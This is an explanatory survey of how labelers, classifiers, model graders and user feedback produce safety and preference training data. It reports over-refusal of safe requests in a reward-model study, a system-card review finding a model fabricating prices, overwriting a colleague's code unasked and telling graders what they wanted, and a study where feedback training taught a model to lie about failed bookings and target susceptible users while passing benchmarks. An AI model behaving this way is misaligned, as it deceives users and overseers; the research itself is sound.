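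To train a classifier or a reward model to recognize abuse, people must also read and label examples of it. Fernandes and colleagues cite research on the harm that prolonged work of this kind can cause, and a report in *Time* magazine about labelers who earned $2 an hour or less for labeling toxic content. In the American survey, workers mentioned racism, suicide, the sexual abuse of children and videos of people dying. One said that the work could leave them lethargic, sick or unable to continue.

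Most could refuse such tasks or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their jobs if they did not sign a consent form, and one worker feared that refusing would leave no tasks to do. As a result, the people who decide what counts as too violent or too cruel may be those who can least afford to refuse the work. Long exposure could also change what they find shocking, and so change the standard that a model learns. Limiting the time workers spend on this material would protect them and the quality of their labels, but only 1% of respondents said their employer had such a limit. Another gap was mental health support, which 62% said their employer did not offer.

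## How labelers and machines divide the judging

Developers often combine labelers and classifiers in a loop. People write a policy that defines each kind of harm, and labelers apply it to a small set of texts. A classifier learns from their labels and scores a much larger pool. Developers then pick the texts whose labels would improve the classifier most and send them to the labelers. They retrain the classifier with the new labels and repeat the process.

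In active learning, a classifier's scores determine what people label next. Labeling a random sample is simpler, and it works well for common kinds of text but poorly for rare ones.

### Finding rare harms

OpenAI had difficulty finding examples when it built a classifier for sexual, hateful, violent, harassing and self-harm text, as described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Of the user prompts it sampled, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. Labelers would have to read almost six million random prompts to find 1,000 hateful threats. OpenAI made the classifier to screen the use of finished models, but a developer building a pretraining filter has the same difficulty.

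The loop can't start without a classifier, and public datasets had few usable examples of self-harm or graphic violence to train it on. The team had GPT-3 write some from a template with random details, such as the narrator's age and a word to include, and then labeled the results.

After that, the team repeatedly drew a large random sample of real traffic, masked personal details and scored the texts with the latest classifier. It chose texts for labeling in three ways. Some had a high score for a category, so they were probably harmful. Others scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain and a label would be most informative. The rest were chosen at random, which kept part of the training data similar to real use. Of the three methods, only random selection can find harmful texts that the classifier scores near zero.

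To test the method, Markov and colleagues started two classifiers on the same 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, they added about 2,000 texts from a pool of 500,000, chosen by active learning for one classifier and at random for the other. The table shows how much of the added text was harmful.

| Category | Random sampling | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful category | 3.4% | About 40% |
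| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |

Active learning also improved the classifier more in every category. But hateful threats still made up only 0.67% of the labels, or about 13 in a batch of 2,000. For the rarest categories, the team gave GPT-3 some real examples and had it write more, which people then checked and labeled.

Text from real use was hard to replace. On self-harm, a classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score only to 0.086, while adding a further 60,000 labeled texts from real traffic raised it to 0.621.

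### Repairing the policy and the labels

Disagreement among labelers often showed that the policy was unclear. OpenAI regularly reviewed borderline texts and cases where outside labelers and its own auditors had chosen different labels, then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions. Finer categories also helped. For example, the policy separates supporting a hateful statement from quoting one to comment on it, a distinction that Microsoft's prompted model often got wrong.

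Auditors couldn't rely on the labelers' overall accuracy. If 0.04% of texts involve self-harm, a labeler who marks everything harmless is right 99.96% of the time. For each category, auditors checked ten texts that labelers had marked harmful, to look for false alarms, and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%, to look for harmful texts that labelers had missed. Twenty texts are enough to notice that a labeler has misunderstood a category, but too few to measure small differences. The check also can't find harmful texts that both the labelers and the classifier missed.

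To find individual labeling mistakes, the team split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other half. They flagged every text whose label didn't match the classifier's prediction and audited a random sample of these. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, labelers relabeled all the flagged texts.

A classifier can also learn false patterns from correct labels. Of 21 training examples with the phrase "all immigrants", 17 were harmful, and the classifier sometimes treated the phrase itself as hateful. Staff who tried to fool the classifier found that it gave a high hate score to "I hate black cats!" The team then created synthetic sentences that applied the same insults to groups of people and to objects such as a black blanket, and labeled only those about people hateful. After the team added 69,000 synthetic examples, the score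 for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

### A few hundred expert labels instead of 100,000

Google has used a similar loop to find ads that break its rules. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) use the example of clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of ads. A language model first labels a large set of ads using a written description of clickbait. A program then groups the ads under each label by similarity. Where clickbait groups overlap with harmless ones, it finds pairs of very similar ads with different labels, and experts decide the correct label for each ad. One label in each pair is probably wrong, so the experts spend their time on cases near the boundary of the policy.

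Google uses some of the experts' labels to train the model and the rest to test it, then repeats the process until the model stops improving. Krause and Chang compared this with training on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. They tried both approaches on an easier and a harder task, using two small models with 3.25 billion and 1.8 billion parameters. The table shows kappa.

| Comparison | Easier task | Harder task |
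|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowdworkers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 3.25-billion model with experts, after crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25-billion model with experts, after expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1.8-billion model with experts, after crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion model with experts, after expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The 3.25-billion-parameter model agreed with experts much better after training on 250 to 450 expert labels than after training on 100,000 crowd labels. The 1.8-billion-parameter model did about as well with either set, so its only gain was needing fewer labels. Both models stopped improving well before they agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The 10,000-fold reduction in the post's title refers to larger models that Google uses in production, for which the post gives no kappa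 values.

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the experts' knowledge and how much from the choice of ads, because it changed both at once. The expert set consisted of carefully chosen difficult cases, about 40% of them violations, while only about 5% of the crowd labels marked violations. Krause and Chang report that in their experience labels need a kappa above 0.8 to reliably beat crowdsourced data, which suggests that choosing good examples isn't enough. The kappa values were measured on difficult cases, and agreement on ordinary ads is probably higher.

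A small training set is also easier to update when the policy changes. The new rules may make 100,000 old labels useless, but experts can relabel a few hundred ads in days.

### Grading from written principles

In these loops, people still supply the labels that the classifier learns from, but a model grader with a written policy can take over that job too. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic did this for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI*. People wrote about ten principles, and the model did the rest in two stages:

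1. The model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. It then criticized each answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, often several times. Anthropic trained the model to imitate the final versions.
2. The new model wrote pairs of answers, and a model grader chose the one that better satisfied a principle. These choices trained a reward model, together with human labels for helpfulness.

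Bai and colleagues wanted to correct a fault in an earlier assistant. Crowdworkers had rewarded its evasive answers to harmful requests, so it learned to avoid controversial questions altogether. The new assistant explained its objections instead, and crowdworkers preferred it to the assistant trained on human labels for harm. However, they had been told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favored the new assistant.

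A short list of principles is easier to inspect than tens of thousands of private labels. But a principle such as "choose the less harmful response" still leaves the grader to decide what counts as harmful. Bai and colleagues warn that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made.

OpenAI tried to leave the grader less discretion. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the company's policy into statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as that it refuses the request or that it contains judgmental language. A model grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. During reinforcement learning, the answer's reward is

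total reward = reward model's score + sum of (weight × probability) over all statements.

The weights are chosen by a short training process, which tries to put every better answer at least one point above every worse one. Suppose that the model should refuse a request, and that the weights are 2 for refusing, −1.5 for judgmental language and −2 for complying. If the grader is certain about each statement, three invented answers would score as follows:

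- Polite refusal: 0.5 + 2 = 2.5
- Judgmental refusal: 0.6 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.1
- Harmful but useful answer: 2.0 − 2 = 0

The reward model in this example learned only from ratings of helpfulness, so without the rules the harmful answer would have won.

Researchers labeled 518 answers by hand to refine the grader's instructions. On these answers, the smallest grader model judged 44% of statements correctly and the largest judged 94%.

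For comparison, Mu and colleagues trained another model on ratings from labelers who had worked with similar instructions for months. The first version refused every safe request in the test. For most safe requests, the labelers had not included a low-rated refusal, so the reward model never learned that refusing could be wrong. Each rating may have been correct, but nobody had told the labelers how many refusals to include. Their ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The team had to add bad refusals by hand and train again.

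Even after the correction, the model trained on human ratings refused about 15% of safe requests, against 3% for the model trained with rules. It was also safer, with no forbidden content in its answers in the researchers' own blind evaluation, compared with 2.7% for the other model. On a public set of unsafe prompts, the rates were 0.2% and 4%. Mu and colleagues prefer their rule-based method because it scores higher on a measure that weights both kinds of error equally. A developer more worried about harmful answers than needless refusals could reasonably choose the model trained on human ratings.

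Anthropic has since moved away from short rules. In January 2026, it published a new constitution for Claude that explains the reasons behind its principles, because rules can work badly in situations that nobody anticipated. The constitution keeps fixed rules for a few of the most dangerous behaviors. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible responses for future models. Explanations cover more cases than a list of true-or-false statements, but it is harder to test whether a grader has applied them correctly.

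OpenAI has a grader that reads the current policy along with each text, so staff can change the policy without retraining the grader. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), its training rewarded it for matching experts' judgements. In biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall select the texts it reviews. OpenAI also released two open-weight versions and tested them on labeled texts published by Markov and colleagues. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives both versions an F1 score of 82.9%, compared with 80.4% and 78.7% for the general models they came from. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than a grader that works from the policy alone.

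### Reviewing a model's own training data

Model graders can also look for problems nobody has defined in advance. The "Training-data review" section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 covers the answers and reasoning the model produced during reinforcement learning. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of these transcripts across much of training. Other Claude models summarized them in stages, and staff explored some of the data directly.

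The review found that the model increasingly made up missing information. In one transcript, a user asked for the total price of three water heaters, with only a number in reply. The model couldn't look up the prices, wrote in its reasoning that it was speculating, and answered $8,400. In another case, it overwrote a colleague's code fix without asking. It also sometimes gave an answer that its reasoning had shown to be wrong, because it expected the grader to want it.

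Training will encourage guessing if it rewards a confident guess more than an admission that the information is missing. The system card doesn't report what rewards these answers received. In later tests, the finished model hallucinated less than its predecessor, so a fault in training transcripts doesn't always appear in the released model.

Anthropic found no clear case of a deceptive or highly surprising action that wasn't at least roughly aimed at solving the task. But it doesn't report recall for the models that wrote the summaries, which can easily omit a single odd step in a long transcript. The review also didn't cover the pretraining corpus.

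### Checking what a filter kept

To find out what a filter has missed, people have to read some of the text it kept. If a share p of the kept documents is harmful, the probability that a random sample of n documents contains no harmful one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing, which is about 3/n. For a sample of 3,000 documents:

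- Upper bound on the share of harmful documents, with 95% confidence: 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%
- Possible misses among one billion kept documents: 0.1% × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000

Even if people find no harmful documents in a sample of 3,000, the full dataset could still contain a million. To lower that upper bound to 1,000, they would have to read three million documents without finding a harmful one. At a minute per document, that would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

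Small samples are more useful for measuring common faults than rare ones. The *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) describes how a small model's developers inspected 385 sampled documents to compare the quality of possible training corpora. A sample of that size can estimate the share of documents with a given fault to within five percentage points. But if one document in a thousand were harmful, the sample would contain no harmful documents 68% of the time.

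Samples can also show what a filter wrongly removed. *CuraWeb* (2026) tested each of its rules on samples that a model labeled and people checked. Standard rules would have kept only about a third of its 39.1 billion documents and, like those Reflection tried, would have discarded too many scientific pages. With adjusted thresholds, the rules kept 34.2 billion. Precision was 90%, so about a tenth of the 4.9 billion removed documents, or nearly half a billion, may still have been worth keeping.

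The calculation for a clean sample assumes that the checker recognizes every harmful document. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) used one language model to discard about 252,000 German TikTok comments that seemed unrelated to immigration. GPT-5.2 then checked 500 of the discarded comments and found none that mentioned immigration. Even if GPT-5.2 made no mistakes, up to 0.6% of the discarded comments, or about 1,500, could have been hostile to immigrants. GPT-5.2 labeled about 5,650 of the kept comments hostile, so the first filter could have kept as few as 79% of the hostile comments. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that a human check would have been stronger evidence.

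People can also correct for a model's errors without rating every document. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having a model rate everything and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of text where the model's ratings are least predictable. In a simple version, a model might label 2% of a corpus harmful. On a random sample, it labels 2.1% harmful and people label 1.6%. Subtracting the 0.5-point difference from 2% gives a corrected estimate of 1.5% for the whole corpus. This corrects the total but not the labels of documents that nobody checked.

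### Replacing labelers with models

Hakimi and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for using model labels. They trained small classifiers on labels from crowdworkers or GPT-5.2 to detect hostility toward immigrants, and tested them on about 1,000 comments, each labeled by several people. The table shows the average F1 score across the hostile and non-hostile categories for classifiers built from four pretrained models.

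| Training labels | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from crowdworkers | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

Three of the four classifiers did about as well with human labels as with the same number of model labels. Much of the advantage of model labels came from being able to afford more of them. Using a model also spared people from reading thousands more hostile comments.

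The wording of the question affected how both people and models labeled comments. When a pilot study asked crowdworkers only whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, their agreement was barely better than chance. The researchers then split the question in two, asking first whether the comment mentioned immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrayed the groups negatively. People agreed with each other more, and GPT-5.2's labels became more like theirs. The share of welfare comments it labeled hostile fell from 62% to 34%, almost exactly the human rate. On border control, it still labeled comments hostile far more often than people did.

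Active learning gave no reliable advantage over random sampling in this study. An earlier filter had concentrated the relevant comments, and GPT-5.2 labeled about 22% of them hostile, so a random sample contained plenty of hostile comments. OpenAI's active learning loop helped much more because the harms it targeted were hundreds of times rarer.

Other evidence is less favorable to models. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) cites a benchmark in which systems trained on model labels consistently did worse than systems trained on human labels. *DALL* (2026) cites research in which small models became better labelers than GPT-3.5 after training on a small amount of expert-labeled data. But GPT-3.5 is now very old, and *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) reports that several small models working together performed about as well as human labelers. Even a strong model still needs testing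 on real text, as Anthropic's experiment with weapons filters showed.

A developer can decide case by case whether to use a model or a human labeler. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's labels match those of a group of people at least as well as another person's would. This works best when the group's shared opinion is a sensible target. For subjective questions, *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that developers must also choose who labels each text, and might ask a particular person from a minority instead of a model.

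Model labels can also make errors harder for human reviewers to catch. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, classifiers trained on crowdworkers' labels were more than 90% confident in 2 to 14% of their errors. With GPT-5.2's labels, the share was 11 to 30%. If a developer sends reviewers only the texts a classifier is unsure about, they will never see these confident mistakes. People who review a model's labels may also accept them too readily, a tendency that *DALL* calls automation bias. Asking reviewers for their own label before showing them the model's would reduce this risk but save less time.

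The case for keeping human labelers is strongest for the data used to test a filter or grader. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* examines tests made of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not. When a model instead of people decided which pairs were valid, the tests became easier for language models, probably because the model rejected pairs that other models also find difficult. If a developer lets a model choose or label the test documents for a harm filter, the test could likewise omit the hardest cases and make the filter look better than it is.

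## How user feedback and conversations become training data

Labelers and model graders judge answers to requests that a developer has selected, whereas users write their own requests, and many later find out whether the answer worked. Developers collect users' explicit ratings, implicit signs of satisfaction, and conversations.

### What users supply

An explicit rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, an emoji reaction or a written comment on an answer. It measures whether the user liked the answer at that moment, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't show why. It also covers only one answer, whereas a labeler usually compares several answers to the same prompt. The standard method of training a reward model requires such comparisons, so to use single ratings, developers have to adapt the method or train a separate model to predict which answers will get a thumbs-up.

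Implicit signs are things users do without meaning to rate anything. Someone who repeats a request probably didn't get what they wanted, and someone who asks for a small change probably got most of it. Other signs are harder to interpret. A user who leaves may have what they needed or may have given up, and one who keeps writing may be enjoying the conversation or repeatedly correcting the model. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) used a large language model to classify users' reactions in real chats from WildChat, and about half the reactions in one set were classified as unclear.

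Conversations show what people ask for and how often, but they don't come with ratings of the model's answers. They are the most plentiful of these materials because users produce them without any extra effort. A developer can give the requests to labelers or have a model write new answers to them.

Ratings are scarcer because users have to stop and press a button. In their explanations of how they use feedback, OpenAI and Anthropic don't state what share of answers users rate or which users do so. Even a small difference in willingness to rate can distort the result. Suppose that 90,000 of 100,000 answers satisfy the user, and that users rate 0.5% of the satisfactory answers and 2% of the unsatisfactory ones. The developer receives 450 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, so about 31% of the ratings are negative even though only 10% of the answers were unsatisfactory.

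Heavy users and popular features can also dominate the conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tries to prevent this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Filters first remove unsafe and private material, then a program drops prompts that closely resemble others. Finally, Meta adjusts the mix by language, region and purpose. No character may supply more than 3% of the conversations, and at least 10% must be opening exchanges.

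A selection rule can bring the imbalance back. Meta first looked for difficult prompts by choosing those whose answers its reward model scored lowest on average. But the reward model gave lower scores in long conversations regardless of answer quality, so this method selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. Meta then switched to prompts whose answers varied most in score.

Conversations also go out of date. Meta trained one copy of a model on prompts from conversations with its latest version and another on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test with real users, engagement among active users was 10.6% higher with the first copy. Old conversations contain the old model's writing style, which a new model can pick up. In another experiment, the reward model scored answers with all emojis removed, so it couldn't reward emoji use. The model still went from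 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer during training, because it imitated the earlier messages in each conversation.

### Project Lily

In September 2026, Cox, in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), revealed that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. The report draws on leaked instructions, internal messages and prompts from the project. A conversation goes through these steps:

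1. A version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that detects personal details, removes those it finds.
2. A contractor chooses a task in a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation.
3. The contractor summarizes what the user seems to want.
4. The contractor rates and critiques several responses that ChatGPT has generated.

The instructions describe a good response as one that understands the user's intent, gives accurate help and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors also train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human. They have to escalate tasks that contain a possible safety concern or personal information. The project is separate from OpenAI's reviews of users who appear to be planning to hurt someone.

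In Project Lily, users supply the requests, a filter masks details, and contract labelers judge the answers. An advantage over training on users' own ratings is that labelers have less reason to reward an answer for flattering somebody else. But they don't have the user's problem and usually can't find out whether the advice worked. Writing a summary first probably helps, because labelers have to decide what the user meant before choosing the answer that reads best.

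Contractors sometimes see a summary above the prompt of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. It describes what the person has used the chatbot for and can include where they live. This can help contractors interpret a request, since a question about a drug dose, for example, means something different from a nurse than from a worried teenager. It also gives a stranger more personal information than the prompt alone. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote, which suggests that they didn't expect anyone to read it.

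### What the privacy filter can miss

OpenAI released an open-weight version of Privacy Filter in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, 2026). The model reads a text in one pass and labels each token. OpenAI designed it to find eight kinds of detail: private people's names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, as well as account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It uses the surrounding words to distinguish, for example, a private person's name from a public figure's.

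On a public benchmark, the filter had a recall of 98% and a precision of 94%. Even at that recall, mistakes add up over a conversation. If a conversation contains ten personal details and the filter misses each one independently 2% of the time, the probability that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%.

OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, and that it makes more mistakes when there is little context, as in short messages. Its performance may also vary between languages, alphabets and naming customs. OpenAI raised the filter's F1 score on one specialized kind of text from 54% to 96% by fine-tuning it on a small amount of similar data. The company uses a fine-tuned version internally, so the filter may work better on ChatGPT conversations than the published scores suggest, but it gives no error rates for that version.

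The eight categories also leave out much that can identify a person. A rare illness, an employer and the name of a small town may together identify someone, even if none of them counts as private under the filter's definition. OpenAI states that the filter is "not an anonymization tool".

Masking too much also makes answers harder to judge. In OpenAI's example, masking removes both the sender's name and the launch date from an email about a product launch. A contractor who had to judge ChatGPT's answer to a question about that schedule couldn't tell whether the date was right.

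### What a thumb permits

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* set out the rules for personal accounts. The companies have opposite defaults on whether user data is used for training.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | OpenAI may train on them unless the user opts out | Anthropic may train on them if the user allows it |
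| Temporary or incognito chats | No training | No training to improve Claude |
| Conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out | Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it |

A user who rates the twelfth answer in a conversation therefore also gives the developer the previous eleven. The developer needs some of this context to understand the rating, but a user who has opted out of training may not expect one click to make an exception for that conversation. Because of this exception, users who have opted out appear in OpenAI's training data only through conversations they rated, which are probably unusually good or bad.

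When OpenAI users opt out of training, the choice applies only to new conversations. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, so personal accounts are over-represented in its training data. Anthropic may train models on conversations it has flagged for safety review, including models for the team that enforces its usage policy. According to its training summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic may also include data from its employees' use of unreleased models. Employees can report problems before a model is released, but they are not typical users.

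Users may know that a company trains on their conversations without knowing that people read them. As of August 2026, OpenAI's help page on data use explained the training but didn't mention human readers. Cox asked the company where it tells users about these readers. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, OpenAI pointed to a help page only after the story had appeared. Anthropic confirmed that people review conversations from users who have switched on the training setting, and said it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats.

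Constantin argues that European law requires OpenAI to tell users about the contractors who receive their data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must tell people about such recipients when it collects their data, even if the recipients couldn't identify them. The case didn't involve OpenAI, but if the same reasoning applies, OpenAI must tell users about its contractors even if it hides usernames from them.

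### What users reward with a thumbs-up

Meta had both user signals and paid annotators' judgements for its AI characters, so it could compare them. Nie and colleagues trained small models to predict whether an answer would lead the user to continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write a comment. The predictions for continuing and for a thumbs-up were the most reliable. These two mostly favored the same versions of the chat model as Meta's main reward model, which was trained on the annotators' choices.

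But the predictions had several biases. Users often left the model's clarifying questions unrated, then rated its final, concrete answer. A model trained on these ratings will favor long answers over useful questions. Someone who wants a gift idea might get ten suggestions when a question about the budget would have helped more.

Thumbs-up also clustered at the end of conversations, where people say thank you and good night and the model replies with flattery. The prediction model then treated the flattery as a reason for the approval, even if the user was pleased with an answer several messages earlier. More generally, it gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier and too little to the quality of the latest answer.

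The ratio of positive to negative ratings also depended on the task. If, for example, users gave a thumbs-up in nine out of ten ratings of generated images but only six out of ten ratings of romantic role-play, a model could predict ratings fairly well by recognizing the task, without learning what makes a good image or a good reply.

Nie and colleagues describe these biases but don't measure their size. Their product is also meant for entertainment and social contact, and people who ask for facts or help with work may use the thumb buttons differently. Still, most of these biases come from how people use such buttons, so any chatbot that has them could show the same biases.

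One of Meta's chat model updates failed because the model was trained too hard against a learned score. After reinforcement learning, the reward model scored the twelfth version higher than its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, compared with 50 to 65% for successful updates. On prompts from Meta's internal testers, it scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Training had improved the model's reward scores more than its appeal to users, and the new version used far too many emojis.

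Because of the biases and this failure, Meta uses the predicted user signals as extra scores for ranking candidate answers rather than as a direct reward. The chat model writes several answers to a prompt, and the highest-ranked one becomes an example for later training if its score is high enough. A bias can still affect which answer is chosen, but only among answers the model already writes. Reinforcement learning would keep changing the model toward whatever scored higher, including answers that exploit the bias. Ranking doesn't fully remove the problem, because Meta repeats the process for every version and small preferences can build up.

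### Trolls and polite users

Some feedback is worthless or hostile. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt to deal with this, examined conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot that Meta had released that year. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those were rude or inappropriate.

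To test ways of filtering out such users, the researchers trained a classifier to recognize unsafe messages using labels from simulated users, who each supplied about ten. Half were helpers, who labeled everything correctly, and half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The classifier's error rate was 4% with the helpers alone and rose to 31% when the trolls were included.

The first remedy was to delete individual labels that disagreed with a classifier's predictions, much like OpenAI's check for labeling mistakes. This lowered the error rate to 19%. Judging each user's labels together worked better, because a single disagreement may be the classifier's mistake, but someone who disagrees with it eight times out of ten is probably a troll. Removing the most suspicious users, and then the suspicious labels of everyone else, lowered the error rate to 12%. Knowing exactly who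 the trolls were and removing their data would have lowered it to 8%.

No method worked against trolls who sent only subtly offensive messages and marked them all safe. The error rate was 21% without filtering, and all but one of the methods raised it. The data contained no correctly labeled examples of such messages, so the classifier had little to compare them with.

The experiment assumed that half of all users were trolls, which is extreme, and its classifier was tiny by current standards. It also didn't test whether judging users by how often they disagree with others silences an honest minority, as can happen with paid labelers. The method also requires the developer to know which ratings came from the same user. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations, which protects privacy but makes users who troll repeatedly harder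 to spot.

People can also coordinate dishonest ratings to steer a model on purpose, so feedback from real accounts isn't necessarily sincere.

Sincere users can also mislead a model, as Kongsilp found in November 2026 with two small models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. A model did 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful. In the first setting, the smaller model shopped online for a simulated user. Its test score started at about 13 out of 100, and when the judge knew the true outcome, it rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there.

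Kongsilp then used a judge that was given only the user's request and reaction. As people often do, some of the simulated users thanked the model warmly after it failed. One ended a failed attempt to buy shoes with "thank you so much for trying to help me!", and the judge counted this as full approval. In three of five runs, the model trained on one to three of these failures on the first night. Its score fell to between 0 and 3 by the next day and never recovered.

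A stricter judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1% of polite complaints and farewells after a failure as successes, compared with 15.8% for the earlier judge. Four of the five runs then reached scores between 53 and 60 after two weeks. But clear praise was rare, so the model learned from only about two attempts a day, while the judge with access to the outcomes accepted at least 20 a day. By day 60, the four runs had declined to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of their lessons were correct. Kongsilp doesn't know why. The runs may have had too few lessons, but in an earlier experiment some runs kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

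Interpreting users' reactions more accurately doesn't help when users don't know what happened. In the second setting, the model worked in customer service and changed bookings and orders in a database that customers couldn't see. The customers' thanks were sincere, and the judge interpreted them correctly, but the model had failed in 80% of the conversations the judge accepted. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4%. The rate also fell, to 13%, when the model learned only from real successes, so feedback wasn't the only cause.

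Three bad examples are unlikely to ruin a commercial model trained on a large, mixed collection. Kongsilp's users were simulated, and in the shop the model mostly learned to complete a purchase. The problem in customer service also applies to larger models, because their users can't see the database either.

### Models that treat susceptible users differently

In Kongsilp's experiments, users approved of failures by accident. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to cause such approval. They started with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and was then trained to give more of the kinds of answer they liked.

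Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to tell users that a failed flight booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model left out the risks. In conversations that resembled therapy, it encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or steal.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such answers. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic, so that only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their character descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The descriptions often suggested that susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result was similar when the researchers left out this hint.

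A calculation with invented approval rates shows why training leads to this. Suppose that 80% of ordinary users approve of responsible advice, but only 20% of susceptible ones do, while 80% of susceptible users approve of harmful encouragement:

- Responsible advice for everyone: 98% × 80% + 2% × 20% = 78.8% approval
- Encouragement for susceptible users only: 98% × 80% + 2% × 80% = 80% approval

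Training favors the second policy because its average is higher. A developer who watched only the average would see a small improvement.

Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training data, in some runs up to 75% of the total, but this barely reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy setting. It improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model appeared safer than it was. Even without these examples, a model that targeted only 2% of users scored about the same on those tests as it had before training, because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered its harmful behavior.

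The researchers also had a second model remove conversations with harmful answers before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chat model learned to talk users out of bookings instead of lying about them, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was less able to detect this subtler manipulation, which training can still reward if a filter removes only obvious cases.

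Paid labelers are less exposed to this kind of targeting. A model usually has no information about the labeler who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most labelers share. A chatbot that stores memories of its users has much more information about the person judging it. Developers who want to reward user approval therefore have a reason to hide these memories during training, although hiding them would also make it harder to teach the model to use them well.

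All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers wrote some of them to be easily influenced. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people, published at about the same time, in which ordinary training on human feedback made a model better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right. Later studies addressed parts of the problem. Kongsilp's customer service experiment shows that users may thank a model when its failures are hidden from them, even if it hasn't learned to lie, and Meta found the link between flattery and thumbs ratings in real conversations. Neither study tested whether a commercial model treats susceptible users differently.

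### What only real use reveals

Despite these problems, users find faults that filters and labelers miss. After launch, Meta saw in live conversations that its characters often answered Hindi speakers in English or added unrequested translations. The reward model had made this worse by scoring English answers to Hindi prompts higher, so an automatic check using that model would have missed the fault. Meta trained on examples from the failed conversations and collected extra comparisons from annotators to correct the reward model. Wrong-language answers then fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations from 64.4% to 1.1% on a difficult test.

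Other faults are visible only across many conversations. Meta's characters overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown". A labeler who reads one answer has no reason to object to either phrase, but people who chat with a character every day soon notice the repetition. Meta removed the phrases from its training data and reduced their use in live conversations by 60%.

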